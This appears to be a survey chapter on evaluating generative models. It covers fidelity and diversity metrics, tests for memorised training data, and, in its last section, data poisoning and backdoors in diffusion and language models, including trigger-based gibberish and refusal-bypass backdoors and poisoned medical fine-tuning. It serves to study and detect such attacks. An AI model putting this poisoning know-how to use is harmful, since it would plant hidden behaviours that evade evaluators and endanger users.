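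A lower Chamfer-fidelity isn't always better. With Inception features and 10,000 images in each set, real photographs scored about 10.6 and images from iMF-XL/2 scored 10.50, so the generated images were closer to the reference photographs than other real photographs were. This is probably because typical examples are closer to everything than unusual ones are, as with the averaged digits that beat real digits on Parzen-window estimates.

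As an extreme case, suppose the data have 1,000 independent, normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, and each set has 10,000 samples. A perfect model would score about 41 on both Chamfer distances, where lower is better. A model that produced the average example every time would score better on both, with about 29 on fidelity and 32 on coverage. FID would detect this failure because the model's output has no spread. Features of real images are far from independent, so the effect is probably much smaller in practice, but the Chamfer distances shouldn't replace a comparison of the two distributions as a whole.

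The encoder also affects the result. Vashist and colleagues tried five encoders on sets of real photographs, and Chamfer-coverage improved with each of them as the set grew, but this doesn't show that different encoders would rank generators in the same order. Rescaling the features can also change which generator scores better. BigGAN had a slightly worse Chamfer-fidelity than the one-step version of IMM when they scaled all DINOv2 feature vectors to the same length (81.8 against 80.5), and a marginally better one when they didn't (43.3 against 43.4). The choice affected ordinary precision more, moving BigGAN's from 0.12 to 0.23.

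Finally, the Chamfer distance rewards copying. An exact copy of a reference image is at distance zero from it, and the benchmark's reference images came from the ImageNet training set, so a lookup table that returned exactly those images would score a perfect zero on both measures. Using held-out photographs as the reference removes this direct reward but doesn't penalise copying.

### Curves and one-to-one matching

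Sajjadi and colleagues originally defined precision and recall in 2018 as a curve instead of two numbers. For each positive number λ, the curve has a point with

precision = Σ min(λ p(x), q(x)) and recall = precision / λ

In the animal example, real pictures are half cats, a quarter dogs and a quarter birds. One model draws a quarter cats, a quarter dogs and half birds. Its precision is 1 when λ is very large, and its recall is 1 when λ is very small, so neither end of the curve shows the error. At λ = 1, precision and recall are both 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, because a quarter of the output is birds that should be cats. The model that draws half cats, half dogs and no birds also scores 0.75 at λ = 1, but its recall never exceeds 0.75.

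The common single-number versions of precision and recall estimate only the ends of the curve. In *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) consider the ends unsuitable as targets because any two bell-shaped distributions overlap everywhere to some degree, so their true end values are 1 however far apart they are. For example, if the real data were random static and a model produced one picture of a dog with faint noise added, the model's precision would be 1. Sykes and colleagues instead estimate the whole curve by training simple classifiers to tell real from generated samples, but this needs a lot of data. For one of their estimators, the guaranteed limit on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(1/(d+2)), where N is the number of samples and d the number of features. With only 10 features, halving that limit takes 4,096 times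 as many samples.

Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, keep even more detail by training a network to estimate, for each example,

r(x) = p(x) / [½ p(x) + ½ q(x)]

The result, r, is 1 where the model produces examples at the right frequency, near 0 where it produces far too many and near 2 where it produces far too few. For the model that produces no birds, r is 1 for cats, 0.67 for dogs and 2 for birds. An evaluator can then look for features associated with high or low values of r.

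*CADMA* (2026) addresses a different weakness, that one generated sample can make many real ones count as covered. It finds the largest possible number of one-to-one pairs in which the generated sample lies in the real sample's ball. The balls use k = 70 by default, and CADMA caps their radii at the average to limit the effect of outliers.

Suppose the real points are again 0, 1, 2 and 3, k is 1, and a model produces 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 2.5. Every real ball contains a generated point, so ordinary coverage is 1. But only the point at 2.5 is available for both 2 and 3, so at most three pairs are possible. The results are:

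- capacity-aware coverage, the share of real points with a partner: 3/4
- mode dropping, the share of real points that are covered but have no partner: 1/4
- mode collapse, the surplus of generated points that lie in real balls but have no partner, as a share of the set: 1/4

In tests on artificial clusters and CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers moved generated samples into one cluster or class, or replaced them with outliers. Capacity-aware coverage differed from the expected value by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.209 for ordinary coverage and 0.213 for recall. Clipped coverage, which Salvy, Talbot and Thirion proposed in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025), was second best, with an average difference of 0.035. CADMA indicated that StyleGAN-XL's CIFAR-10 images included too many red cars and no old-style aircraft or roosters.

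These tests suit the method well because the expected values were overlaps between the two distributions. When the clusters are separate, the largest number of pairs gives that same overlap, which is the λ = 1 point on the precision-recall curve. Because capacity-aware coverage reflects this overlap, it isn't purely a measure of diversity. If 30% of a model's output is static, at least 30% of the real samples can't be paired, however varied the rest of the output is. The mode-dropping score counts only regions that the model still covers a little, so once a region is completely empty, the score falls again and only the lower coverage shows the loss.

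### Variety without a reference set

Sometimes there are no suitable real examples to compare with, or the evaluator only wants to know whether the outputs repeat each other. Friedman and Dieng introduced a measure for this in *The Vendi Score* (2022). The evaluator chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items, and puts the similarities between all n outputs in a table K. *VendiRL* (2025) gives the definition:

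Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which add up to 1. The score is the effective number of different items in the set. Take four pictures, three of them copies of one cat and the fourth a dog with a similarity of 0 to the cat. The eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score is exp(0.562), or about 1.75. Four completely different pictures would score 4, and four copies of one picture would score 1.

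*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends this to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to common items. At order 0.1, which is sensitive to rare items, the four pictures score 1.97, because the single dog counts almost as much as the cats. At infinite order, which is most sensitive to duplicates, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, and the pictures score 1.33. The paper recommends a low order for measuring diversity and infinite order for measuring duplication, together with a separate measure of quality.

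Coverage needs a separate measure because a model's outputs can be varied without covering the real data. If different kinds of animal have a similarity of 0 and pictures of the same kind a similarity of 1, the Vendi Score of the real animal pictures equals their Inception Score with a perfect classifier, about 2.8. A model that draws the three animals equally often therefore scores higher than the real pictures on both measures. A model that drew horses instead of birds, in the same proportions, would match the real Vendi Score exactly. Images of random static can score higher still if the similarity function treats them as unrelated. The Vendi Score of real examples is still a useful target, because a much lower score for the model is a sign of lost variety.

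For text, evaluators often count distinct word sequences. The distinct-2 score, for instance, is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. The outputs "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four such sequences, three of them different, so the score is 0.75. Self-BLEU measures how much each output's wording overlaps with that of the others, and a lower score means more variety. Calculating either measure over a whole set of outputs can reveal that a model writes the same varied passage every time, which measuring the entropy of each text separately would miss. However, neither measure accounts for meaning, so ten paraphrases of one answer can look diverse, and randomly chosen words look more diverse than sensible text. A Vendi Score based on similarities from a language encoder can be low for paraphrases if the encoder places them close together, but random words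 may still score well.

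## Testing for copied training data

A model that only replays its training set produces nothing new, but, like the lookup table of training images, it can score very well on fidelity and diversity. Switching to held-out reference images doesn't fix this. Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) found in *Feature Likelihood Divergence* that such a model still had a better FID on CIFAR-10 than the best models they compared it with, because training images are also a sample from the real distribution.

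Comparing a model's FID against training images with its FID against held-out images doesn't expose copying. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) trained diffusion models on small sets of photographs until the models began to copy them. The two FIDs stayed almost equal throughout because the two reference sets have nearly the same distribution.

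Copying also defeats the purpose of artificial patient records. In a 2020 competition, 16 entries turned real intensive-care records into artificial ones, and the judges scored them by how well prediction models trained on the artificial records worked. The winning entry added random noise to the real records, so a hospital that released its output would be publishing slightly altered copies of its patients' records. Alaa and colleagues later found that this entry was competitive on precision and recall but among the worst for copying.

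### Looking at nearest neighbours

Researchers often print generated images beside the most similar training images to show that the model hasn't copied. Theis and colleagues tested how well this works when similarity is measured by plain pixel distance. They cut a 28 by 28 pixel window from the corner of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then moved the window diagonally by one to four pixels and looked up the nearest neighbour of each shifted picture. A shift of two pixels was enough to make a different image the nearest neighbour, although the picture had hardly changed. The nearest neighbour is more likely to change when there are more training images. A model that stored slightly shifted training images would therefore pass this test.

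Measuring distances between encoder features reduces this problem, but it doesn't help if a model has overfitted without producing close copies. For example, the model may be able to generate only a small fraction of all plausible images. No training image will closely match its output, and nobody can view enough samples to notice what is missing.

Better features also leave open how close is too close. Two unrelated photographs of the same kind of car may be very similar.

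### The data-copying test

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, use held-out data to settle this. Held-out examples show how close a new real example normally comes to the training set. The evaluator:

1. finds the distance from each generated sample to its nearest training example
2. does the same for each held-out example
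3. compares every generated distance with every held-out distance, and counts the pairs in which the generated distance is larger (U).

A perfect model should have the larger distance in about half the pairs. With m generated samples and n held-out examples, the test statistic is

z = (U − mn/2) / √[mn(m + n + 1)/12]

A strongly negative z means that the generated samples are closer to the training data than new real data would be.

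Suppose the training points are 0, 10, 20 and 30 on a line:

| | Positions | Distances to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 3, 14, 25, 36 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Generated | −3.5, 1, 10.5, 21.5 | 3.5, 1, 0.5, 1.5 |

Every generated point is nearer to a training point than to a held-out one. The generated distance is larger in only one of the 16 pairs (3.5 against 3), so U is 1 and z is (1 − 8)/√12, or about −2.0. The formula for z needs more than 20 examples in each group, but with so few points we can count the possibilities directly. There are 70 ways to split the eight distances into two groups of four, and two of them give a U of 1 or less, so the probability of such a result by chance is 2/70, or 2.9%.

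The test can detect smaller differences with larger samples. At a one-sided 5% level, the share of pairs in which the generated distance is larger must fall below about 43% with 100 examples in each group, but only below 49.3% with 10,000. If a fraction c of a model's output is exact copies of training data and the rest follows the real distribution, this share is (1 − c)/2. The test would then typically start to detect copying when copies make up about 13% of the output with 100 examples, or 1.3% with 10,000. An evaluator should report the share as well as z, because with enough samples even a very small difference gives a large z.

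The test can also miss copying when other samples offset it. If half of a model's samples are exact copies and the other half are farther from the training data than any held-out example, the share is exactly one half and z is zero. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the data into clusters, run the test in each, and take a weighted average of the z values, which they call C_T. In one VAE trained on handwritten digits, z was −8.54 in one cluster and +3.30 in another. Each cluster needs plenty of held-out data, so with 50 test images per ImageNet class, the researchers could use only three clusters. Samples can still offset each other inside a cluster, and *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) avoids this by examining the area around each training example separately.

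### Closeness without copying

A model's samples can be too close to the training data even if the model never used that data. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) drew real data from a bell-shaped distribution with ten features and a standard deviation of 1. Their model sampled independently of the training set, from the same distribution but with a standard deviation of 0.7. The data-copying test gave a z of −9.8, which looks like blatant copying, because typical samples are close to all real data, including training data.

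The swap test shuffles the labels "training" and "held-out" among the real examples and recomputes the score. A model that hasn't copied may favor typical examples, but it should not favor training examples over held-out ones. For the concentrated model, the test gave a p-value of 0.91.

In the example on the line, the real points nearest to the four generated ones are 0 (twice), 10 and 20, all training points. But 5 of the 70 possible labellings put all three in the training set, so the p-value is 7.1%. The result was significant at the 5% level in the first test but is not in this one, and four samples are too few to draw a conclusion.

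Majhi and Bagchi also recommend counting only near-duplicates, such as samples within a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. They compared methods on 29 image generators, leaving out one borderline case:

| Method | Detected, of 4 that copied | Flagged, of 24 that copied essentially nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Data-copying test, with z as above | 4 | 10 |
| Share of samples whose nearest real image is a training image, with swap test | 4 | 7 |
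| Count of near-duplicates, with swap test | 4 | 0 |

An overfitted model's output can depend on its training images without reproducing any of them, so the seven flagged in the second row are not errors in the swap test. The near-duplicate count is better for privacy, where the question is whether particular examples have leaked. It was also more sensitive. When the researchers planted copies among 500 samples, methods limited to near-duplicates always detected ten copies, while the nearest-image share needed fifty.

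The swap test is exact only if the training and held-out examples are a random split of the same collection. A developer can arrange this before training, but outsiders usually can't.

### Authenticity of each sample

Alaa and colleagues test each generated sample separately instead of testing the model as a whole. They find the training example nearest to the sample, then measure how far that example is from its own nearest neighbour in the training set. If the generated sample is closer to the example than that neighbour is, they call the sample unauthentic. The authenticity score is the share of generated samples that pass this test.

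In the example on the line, the training points are 10 apart and every generated point is within 3.5 of one, so authenticity is 0. The held-out points are all within 6 of a training point, so they would also score 0. As the training set grows, the distance from a new sample to its nearest training point shrinks together with the distance from that point to its nearest neighbor in the training set. This contradicts the assumption by Alaa and colleagues that a new sample almost never comes this close when the training set is large. If points fall at random along a line, about two thirds of new ones fail the test however many training points there are. In many dimensions, about half fail when the points are evenly spread.

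A perfect model can therefore have an authenticity score well below 1. Alaa and colleagues interpret a score of 0.4 as meaning that 60% of patients may have had personal information exposed, which could greatly overstate the risk. The evaluator should score held-out records the same way and use the result as the baseline.

The verdicts are still useful for filtering. When Alaa and colleagues discarded unauthentic and unrealistic records from artificial COVID-19 data, the AUROC of a model trained on the data rose from 0.76 to 0.78.

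### Feature Likelihood Divergence

Jiralerspong and colleagues wanted one score that would get worse with poor fidelity, low diversity or copying. Their Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) works in four steps:

1. pass the training, held-out and generated images through a feature encoder, usually DINOv2
2. place a bell-shaped bump on each generated image's features, and average the bumps to get a density
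3. choose the width of each bump separately, so that the density fits the training images as well as possible
4. compute the log-likelihood of the held-out images under this density.

The score is

FLD = −(100/d) × average log-likelihood − C

where d is the number of features and C is a constant that makes a perfect model score about zero. Lower is better.

This resembles a Parzen-window estimate, but step 3 penalizes copying by making the bump on a copied example so narrow that it gives almost no probability to anything new. With one feature, a bump fitted to a single training point at distance δ has a standard deviation of δ. The generated point at 1 is at distance 1 from the training point at 0, so its bump has a standard deviation of 1 and gives the held-out point at 3 a log density of about −2.9. If the generated point were at 0.01 instead, the standard deviation would be 0.01 and the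 log density about −44,700.

When a model copies only part of the time, the penalty is much smaller, because the remaining bumps still cover the held-out data. If half the samples are copies, the density from the other half is halved. This lowers the log-likelihood by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, plus whatever the model loses by having fewer useful samples. A mixture with static kept a good log-likelihood for the same reason. In experiments by Jiralerspong and colleagues, copying affected FLD less than poor fidelity or low diversity did, unless every sample was a copy. They defend this order because a model that sometimes copies still produces new samples that people can use. That is a reasonable way to judge usefulness, but not privacy.

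One test for copying subtracts the FLD against held-out images from the FLD against training images. A negative gap means that the density fits the training images better than the held-out ones. In an experiment that gradually replaced generated images with altered copies of training images, the gap was the only measure that detected copying under every alteration, although the effect was weaker for large changes such as crops and rotations. C_T failed to detect copying under the largest changes, and authenticity moved in the right direction but never classed a set as overfitted.

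The measures also disagree about real generators. These are results for four ImageNet models, using DINOv2 features:

| Model | FLD | FLD gap | C_T | Authentic samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-Transformer | 11.55 | −0.53 | +125.5 | 86.1% |
| GigaGAN | 8.34 | −0.42 | +98.8 | 82.5% |
| LDM | 3.41 | −0.74 | +33.6 | 69.2% |
| DiT-XL/2 | 1.98 | −0.99 | +22.6 | 65.8% |

DiT-XL/2 has the best FLD but the most negative gap and the lowest authenticity. Its C_T is positive, which would normally mean that its images are too far from the training data. Authenticity and C_T could both fall because better images are closer to all real images. This explains the gap less well, because the gap compares training images with held-out ones. However, fitting the bumps to training images probably makes the gap somewhat negative even without copying.

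A positive C_T doesn't rule out copying. All eight CIFAR-10 models in the comparison had a positive score, but Jiralerspong and colleagues reported near copies from every model whose samples they ranked, especially of a car that appears several times in the training set.

### When image models begin to copy

Studies in 2023 showed that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, could reproduce some of its training images. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) still relies on 446 pairs of images and captions from one of those studies. Such lists need checking, because a generated image and the training image with the same caption often look alike only in showing what the caption describes. When Majhi and Bagchi judged similarity against random images, they got 596 false findings among 2,365 control images. After they switched to controls generated in the same way, 36 of 61 images from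 a benchmark of known copies still counted as copies, with at most 5% of findings expected to be false.

More recent work measures when copying begins. Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion models on parts of CIFAR-10 and drew 500 samples from each:

| Training images | Training steps | Copies among 500 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 483 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 401 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 103 |
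| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

The two results for 1,000 images show that training time matters as well as the amount of data. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained models on small greyscale portraits. The models produced good images after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of training images. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. A developer who stops training between those two points can get good images with no detected copies.

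Diffusion models trained on more images seem to start copying later because of the order in which networks learn. A model that minimised its training loss perfectly would generate only training images. But networks learn broad patterns first, and these are much the same for any large sample of faces. They learn the fine details specific to one training set later, and the more images there are, the longer this takes. The delay isn't just due to each image being repeated less often in a larger set. Models with more data still began copying later when every step used the whole training set, so that all the models had been trained on each image equally often.

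Marion and Wu found the same proportional delay with colour photographs, and also found that larger networks began copying sooner. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports a nearly proportional delay for a diffusion model trained on text. Marion and Wu think the delay largely explains why models trained on very large datasets rarely copy. The delay describes a training set as a whole, but some examples are at much greater risk of being copied. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), which used artificial data, found that models reproduced common kinds of example earlier than rare ones.

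### Duplicated images

A model can copy repeated training examples even when the dataset is large. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, trained a model on all of CIFAR-10 but repeated 64 of the images between 2 and 800 times. The repeated images made up about a fifth of the training examples, yet 16,605 of 50,000 generated samples, or a third, were copies of them. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) found that models copied duplicated images but still generated new ones from the rest of the data.

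Duplicates also interfere with some of the tests. If a training image appears twice, the distance to its nearest neighbour in the training set is zero, so a near copy of it would pass the authenticity rule. Bonnaire and colleagues count a sample as copied if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Two identical training images are equally far from the sample, so a copy of them would not be counted. An evaluator should remove duplicates from the comparison set before using either rule.

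In a second experiment, López Amado and colleagues added images to a training set of 10,000 and drew 100,000 samples. Added images appeared in the output only if the training set contained about eight or more copies of them. To test whether the network had stored any of the others, the researchers started from an image and repeatedly applied the model's noise-removal step, looking for the highest noise level at which the result stayed close to the image. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen images, this method flagged 22% to 88% of the added images that never appeared in the output, depending on the type of image. Tests that use only a model's samples can therefore detect copying, but they can't rule out that the model has stored other training images.

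### Copying in language models

A language model can't store all its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens could store an average of only 0.036 bits per token, though it can still store particular passages in full.

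Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested in *Hubble* what determines which passages a model memorises. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted each selected text between zero and 256 times, choosing the number at random so that they could attribute differences in memorisation to the insertions. The same number of copies led to weaker memorisation in the larger dataset, and the larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a text.

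Memorisation also depended on when a text appeared in training. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter were no longer memorised at the end, while those that appeared only in the last quarter were memorised more strongly than texts spread throughout. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason: learning from other text partly undoes the memorisation of repeated passages, so these passages need more repeats to be memorised.

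The number of exact copies only partly explains why a model memorises a passage. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared passages a model had memorised during further training with similar ones it had not. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median overlap with the rest of the training data was about 4,700 for memorised passages and 35 for the others. Removing exact duplicates would leave most of that overlap.

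An average rate can hide severe cases. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most models had not memorised most books. For Llama 3.1 70B, about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from a large book collection counted as memorised. Yet 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book was in passages that the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing word for word. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figure was 0.4%. As a check, the researchers ran the same measurement on books published after the model's training and found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

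Exact matching gives a lower bound on how much training data a model can reproduce. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. Models can also reveal private facts without producing a near copy. When Wei and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of the same biographies, the models could still supply the personal details, and a search for matching text could miss them.

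## Testing for poisoned training data

In a data-level attack, also called data poisoning, someone alters a model's training data to change how the model behaves. A model trained on altered data can still pass every test for copying. The two main forms of attack need different tests.

One form of poisoning shifts a model's behaviour on a whole topic. If someone adds false claims about vaccines to a training set, the model may discourage vaccination whenever a user asks about it. The other form plants a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored language model might write normally until a prompt contains a certain string of characters, and then produce gibberish. An evaluator can find a topic shift by asking about the topic, but usually needs the trigger to find a backdoor, and the attacker keeps the trigger secret.

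Researchers who poison models to study them know the trigger, so they can measure the attack success rate. This is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

### Why averages miss a backdoor

Let e be the share of inputs on which poisoning changes a model's behaviour, and give every output a score between 0 and 1. The clean and poisoned models score the same on all other inputs, and on the affected ones they differ by at most 1, so

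|poisoned average − clean average| ≤ e

If one input in a million contains the trigger, a model that scored 90% before poisoning still scores at least 89.9999%.

A real test uses only a sample of inputs. Each random input misses the trigger with probability 1 − e, so the chance that n of them include it at least once is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the poisoned behavior, a test with 50,000 samples, the usual number for FID, has about a 5% chance of triggering it at least once. Raising that to 95% takes about 3 million samples. Even if the behavior appears, the evaluator might not notice, because one strange output among 50,000 moves the average of a score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.00002. An attacker can also choose a trigger that nobody would type by accident, which makes the chance per sample far smaller than one in a million.

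A similar limit applies to FID, although FID isn't an average of scores between 0 and 1. If poisoning replaces a share e of the outputs with others whose features lie a distance D away, the square root of FID can rise by at most D√e. Suppose D is 20, roughly twice the nearest-neighbour distance that Vashist and colleagues measured with Inception features. If e is one in a million, an FID of 2.00 could then rise to at most 2.06. Retraining the same model with new seeds could also produce a change of this size, about 3%.

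### Backdoors in image generators

In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, the first study of backdoors in diffusion models, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) placed the trigger in the random noise from which the model starts. In one example, the trigger was a drawing of eyeglasses. The model normally generated faces, but it turned any noise containing the eyeglasses into the same picture of a cat.

The researchers measured each model's FID using ordinary noise. They then added the trigger to the noise and measured the average squared difference between the output and the attacker's target picture, where a value near zero means that the backdoor works. For one CIFAR-10 model, with 20% of the training examples poisoned, the difference was 0.00001, compared with 0.24 for the clean model. The backdoored model also had a better FID, 8.89 compared with 14.83 for the clean model the researchers had started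 from, so a user choosing between the two by FID would have picked the backdoored one. But the backdoored model had also had 50 extra passes through the data, so the result doesn't show that poisoning improves images.

The sampling method also affects the result. In another of their models, the difference from the target was 0.009 with the original sampler but 0.128 with DDIM, a faster sampler, which is close to the 0.148 of a clean model. Someone who knew the trigger but tested only with DDIM might have concluded that the model had no backdoor.

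The main limit of this design is that it gives the attacker a lot of control. Chou and colleagues changed the training procedure as well as the data, and the attack also needs someone to insert the trigger into the starting noise, which users normally generate on their own machines.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, built a benchmark of nine attacks on diffusion models that keeps the measures for triggered and ordinary inputs apart. For ordinary prompts it reports FID and how well the images match the prompt. For triggered prompts it reports the attack success rate and also how much of the rest of the prompt the image still shows. In one test, the trigger was supposed to make the model draw a cat where the prompt asked for a dog. GPT-4o, a commercial model that can interpret images, judged the results:

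| Attack | FID on ordinary prompts | Attack success rate | Rest of the prompt preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 17.67 | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| BadT2I | 17.95 | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| Textual inversion | 18.44 | 88.7% | 30.3% |
| RickRolling | 19.25 | 96.8% | 5.5% |

The FIDs are within 9% of each other, while the success rates range from 40% to 97%. The last column matters for detection. RickRolling almost always produced a cat but lost nearly everything else in the prompt, which a user would probably notice. EvilEdit succeeded less often, but its images otherwise matched the prompt.

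An attack success rate also depends on which model is used to judge it. When Lin and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the judge with an ordinary image classifier, EvilEdit's rate fell from 61.1% to 37.1%. Two papers that use different judges may therefore report very different rates for the same attack.

The benchmark gives little evidence that an attacker can compromise a model just by adding a few pictures to someone else's dataset. BiBadDiff, the attack that poisons a small part of the data, succeeded only 34.1% of the time, and its FID of 105.2 indicates image quality poor enough to put users off. EvilEdit used no poisoned data because it edits the model directly.

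### When the damage appears in another model

People increasingly use generated images to train classifiers, and a poisoned generator can pass a backdoor on to those classifiers. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) poisoned generators of small photographs and traffic signs so that some of the images they produced contained a magenta square, even when nobody gave the generator a trigger. The researchers then trained classifiers on these generators' output and tested them on pictures with and without the square.

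They compared each poisoned generator with a clean one. The poisoned generator's FID differed from the clean one's by −1.79 to +3.16, and was better in 11 of 18 comparisons. For a set of Canadian and American traffic signs, the difference never exceeded 0.39. Yet one classifier trained on the poisoned signs put every sign with the square into the class the attacker had chosen. It got 97.5% of ordinary signs right, 0.7 percentage points below the baseline. Across the datasets and attack types, the attacks' success rate ranged from 18% to 100%.

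FID probably changed so little because a small patch has little effect on the mean and covariance of a whole set's features. The averaging argument doesn't explain why FID missed the squares, because they were common. In one CIFAR-10 generator, they appeared in 28.5% of the images of the poisoned class, or about 2.9% of a set with ten equal classes, so someone who looked at 100 random images would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one. Looking at the images would have worked better here, although Aiken and colleagues chose magenta to make the squares easy to count and say that a real attacker could use something subtler.

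Their design also assumes that the attacker trains the generator and the victim downloads it. They call the changes in FID negligible, though it rose by 3 or more in two CIFAR-10 comparisons. But a victim would not see the rise, because they have no clean version of the generator to compare against.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, came closer to a pure data-level attack. In their main experiments they trained the generator in the standard way and changed only its training images, adding a faint pattern to every picture in one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. All the labels stayed correct, so checking labels would not have helped. They then trained classifiers on an equal mix of real and generated pictures. These are the results for four established kinds of trigger:

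| Trigger | FID of generator | Inception Score of generator | Classifier accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.03 | 10.03 | 94.5% | – |
| SIG | 9.47 | 16.01 | 94.2% | 99.6% |
| LC | 9.11 | 9.41 | 94.4% | 72.2% |
| Narcissus | 9.01 | 11.98 | 94.2% | 63.3% |
| COMBAT | 8.99 | 13.39 | 94.3% | 75.0% |

For three of the triggers, FID stayed within 1% of the clean value, and for two of those it improved slightly. SIG raised FID by about 5%, but it also raised the Inception Score from 10 to 16, which most readers would take for a large improvement. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images didn't reveal the poisoning either, since it was higher than the 93.8% scored by a classifier trained only on clean real images.

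The attack needs a lot of poisoned data, since poisoning the whole class means altering a tenth of the training set. When Lu and colleagues poisoned only half of the class, the success rates for these triggers fell to between 14% and 76%. Ordinary fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion on poisoned pictures gave a success rate of only 2.5% and very poor images. To reach 46.5%, the researchers had to change the training objective and redesign the trigger, which requires more than access to the data.

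### Backdoors in language models

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can read, much of it from public websites. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scaled the training text with model size, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

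To measure the effect, they had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest model's text would have to plant 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many. Souly and colleagues also cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, so planting 420,000 tokens seems feasible.

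The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The model did about as well on standard capability tests as one without the backdoor.

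These experiments tested simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish, switching from English to German or complying with a request. A more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned documents. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that follows, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Evaluators should therefore test the version people will use, and retest it after any further training.

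### Poisoning that shifts a topic

Alber and colleagues (2025) studied data poisoning that needs no trigger. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they replaced 0.001% of a language model's training data with false medical text. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, produced much larger shifts by fine-tuning models on poisoned answers to questions about hospital patients. They used 1,000 patient notes for training and 200 for testing. GPT-4o gave these results:

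| Behaviour on the 200 test notes | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Recommended a harmful drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Suggested an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

Yang and colleagues also gave the models three standard sets of medical exam and research questions. Across nine comparisons, the poisoned model did better than the clean one in three and worse in six. They conclude that poisoning did not noticeably harm general performance, which slightly overstates the result. In the drug task, accuracy on one set of questions fell from 67.7% to 61.2%, about three times the standard error of the difference. But another model they had fine-tuned on clean answers scored 61.6% on the same questions, so 61.2% would not have looked suspicious on its own.

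An average score can also hide poisoning that affects a single topic. If 1% of the questions in a medical benchmark concern vaccines, getting all of them wrong lowers the average score by at most one percentage point, which is about the standard error of the scores in this study. Unlike with a backdoor, an evaluator can choose to ask only about vaccines.

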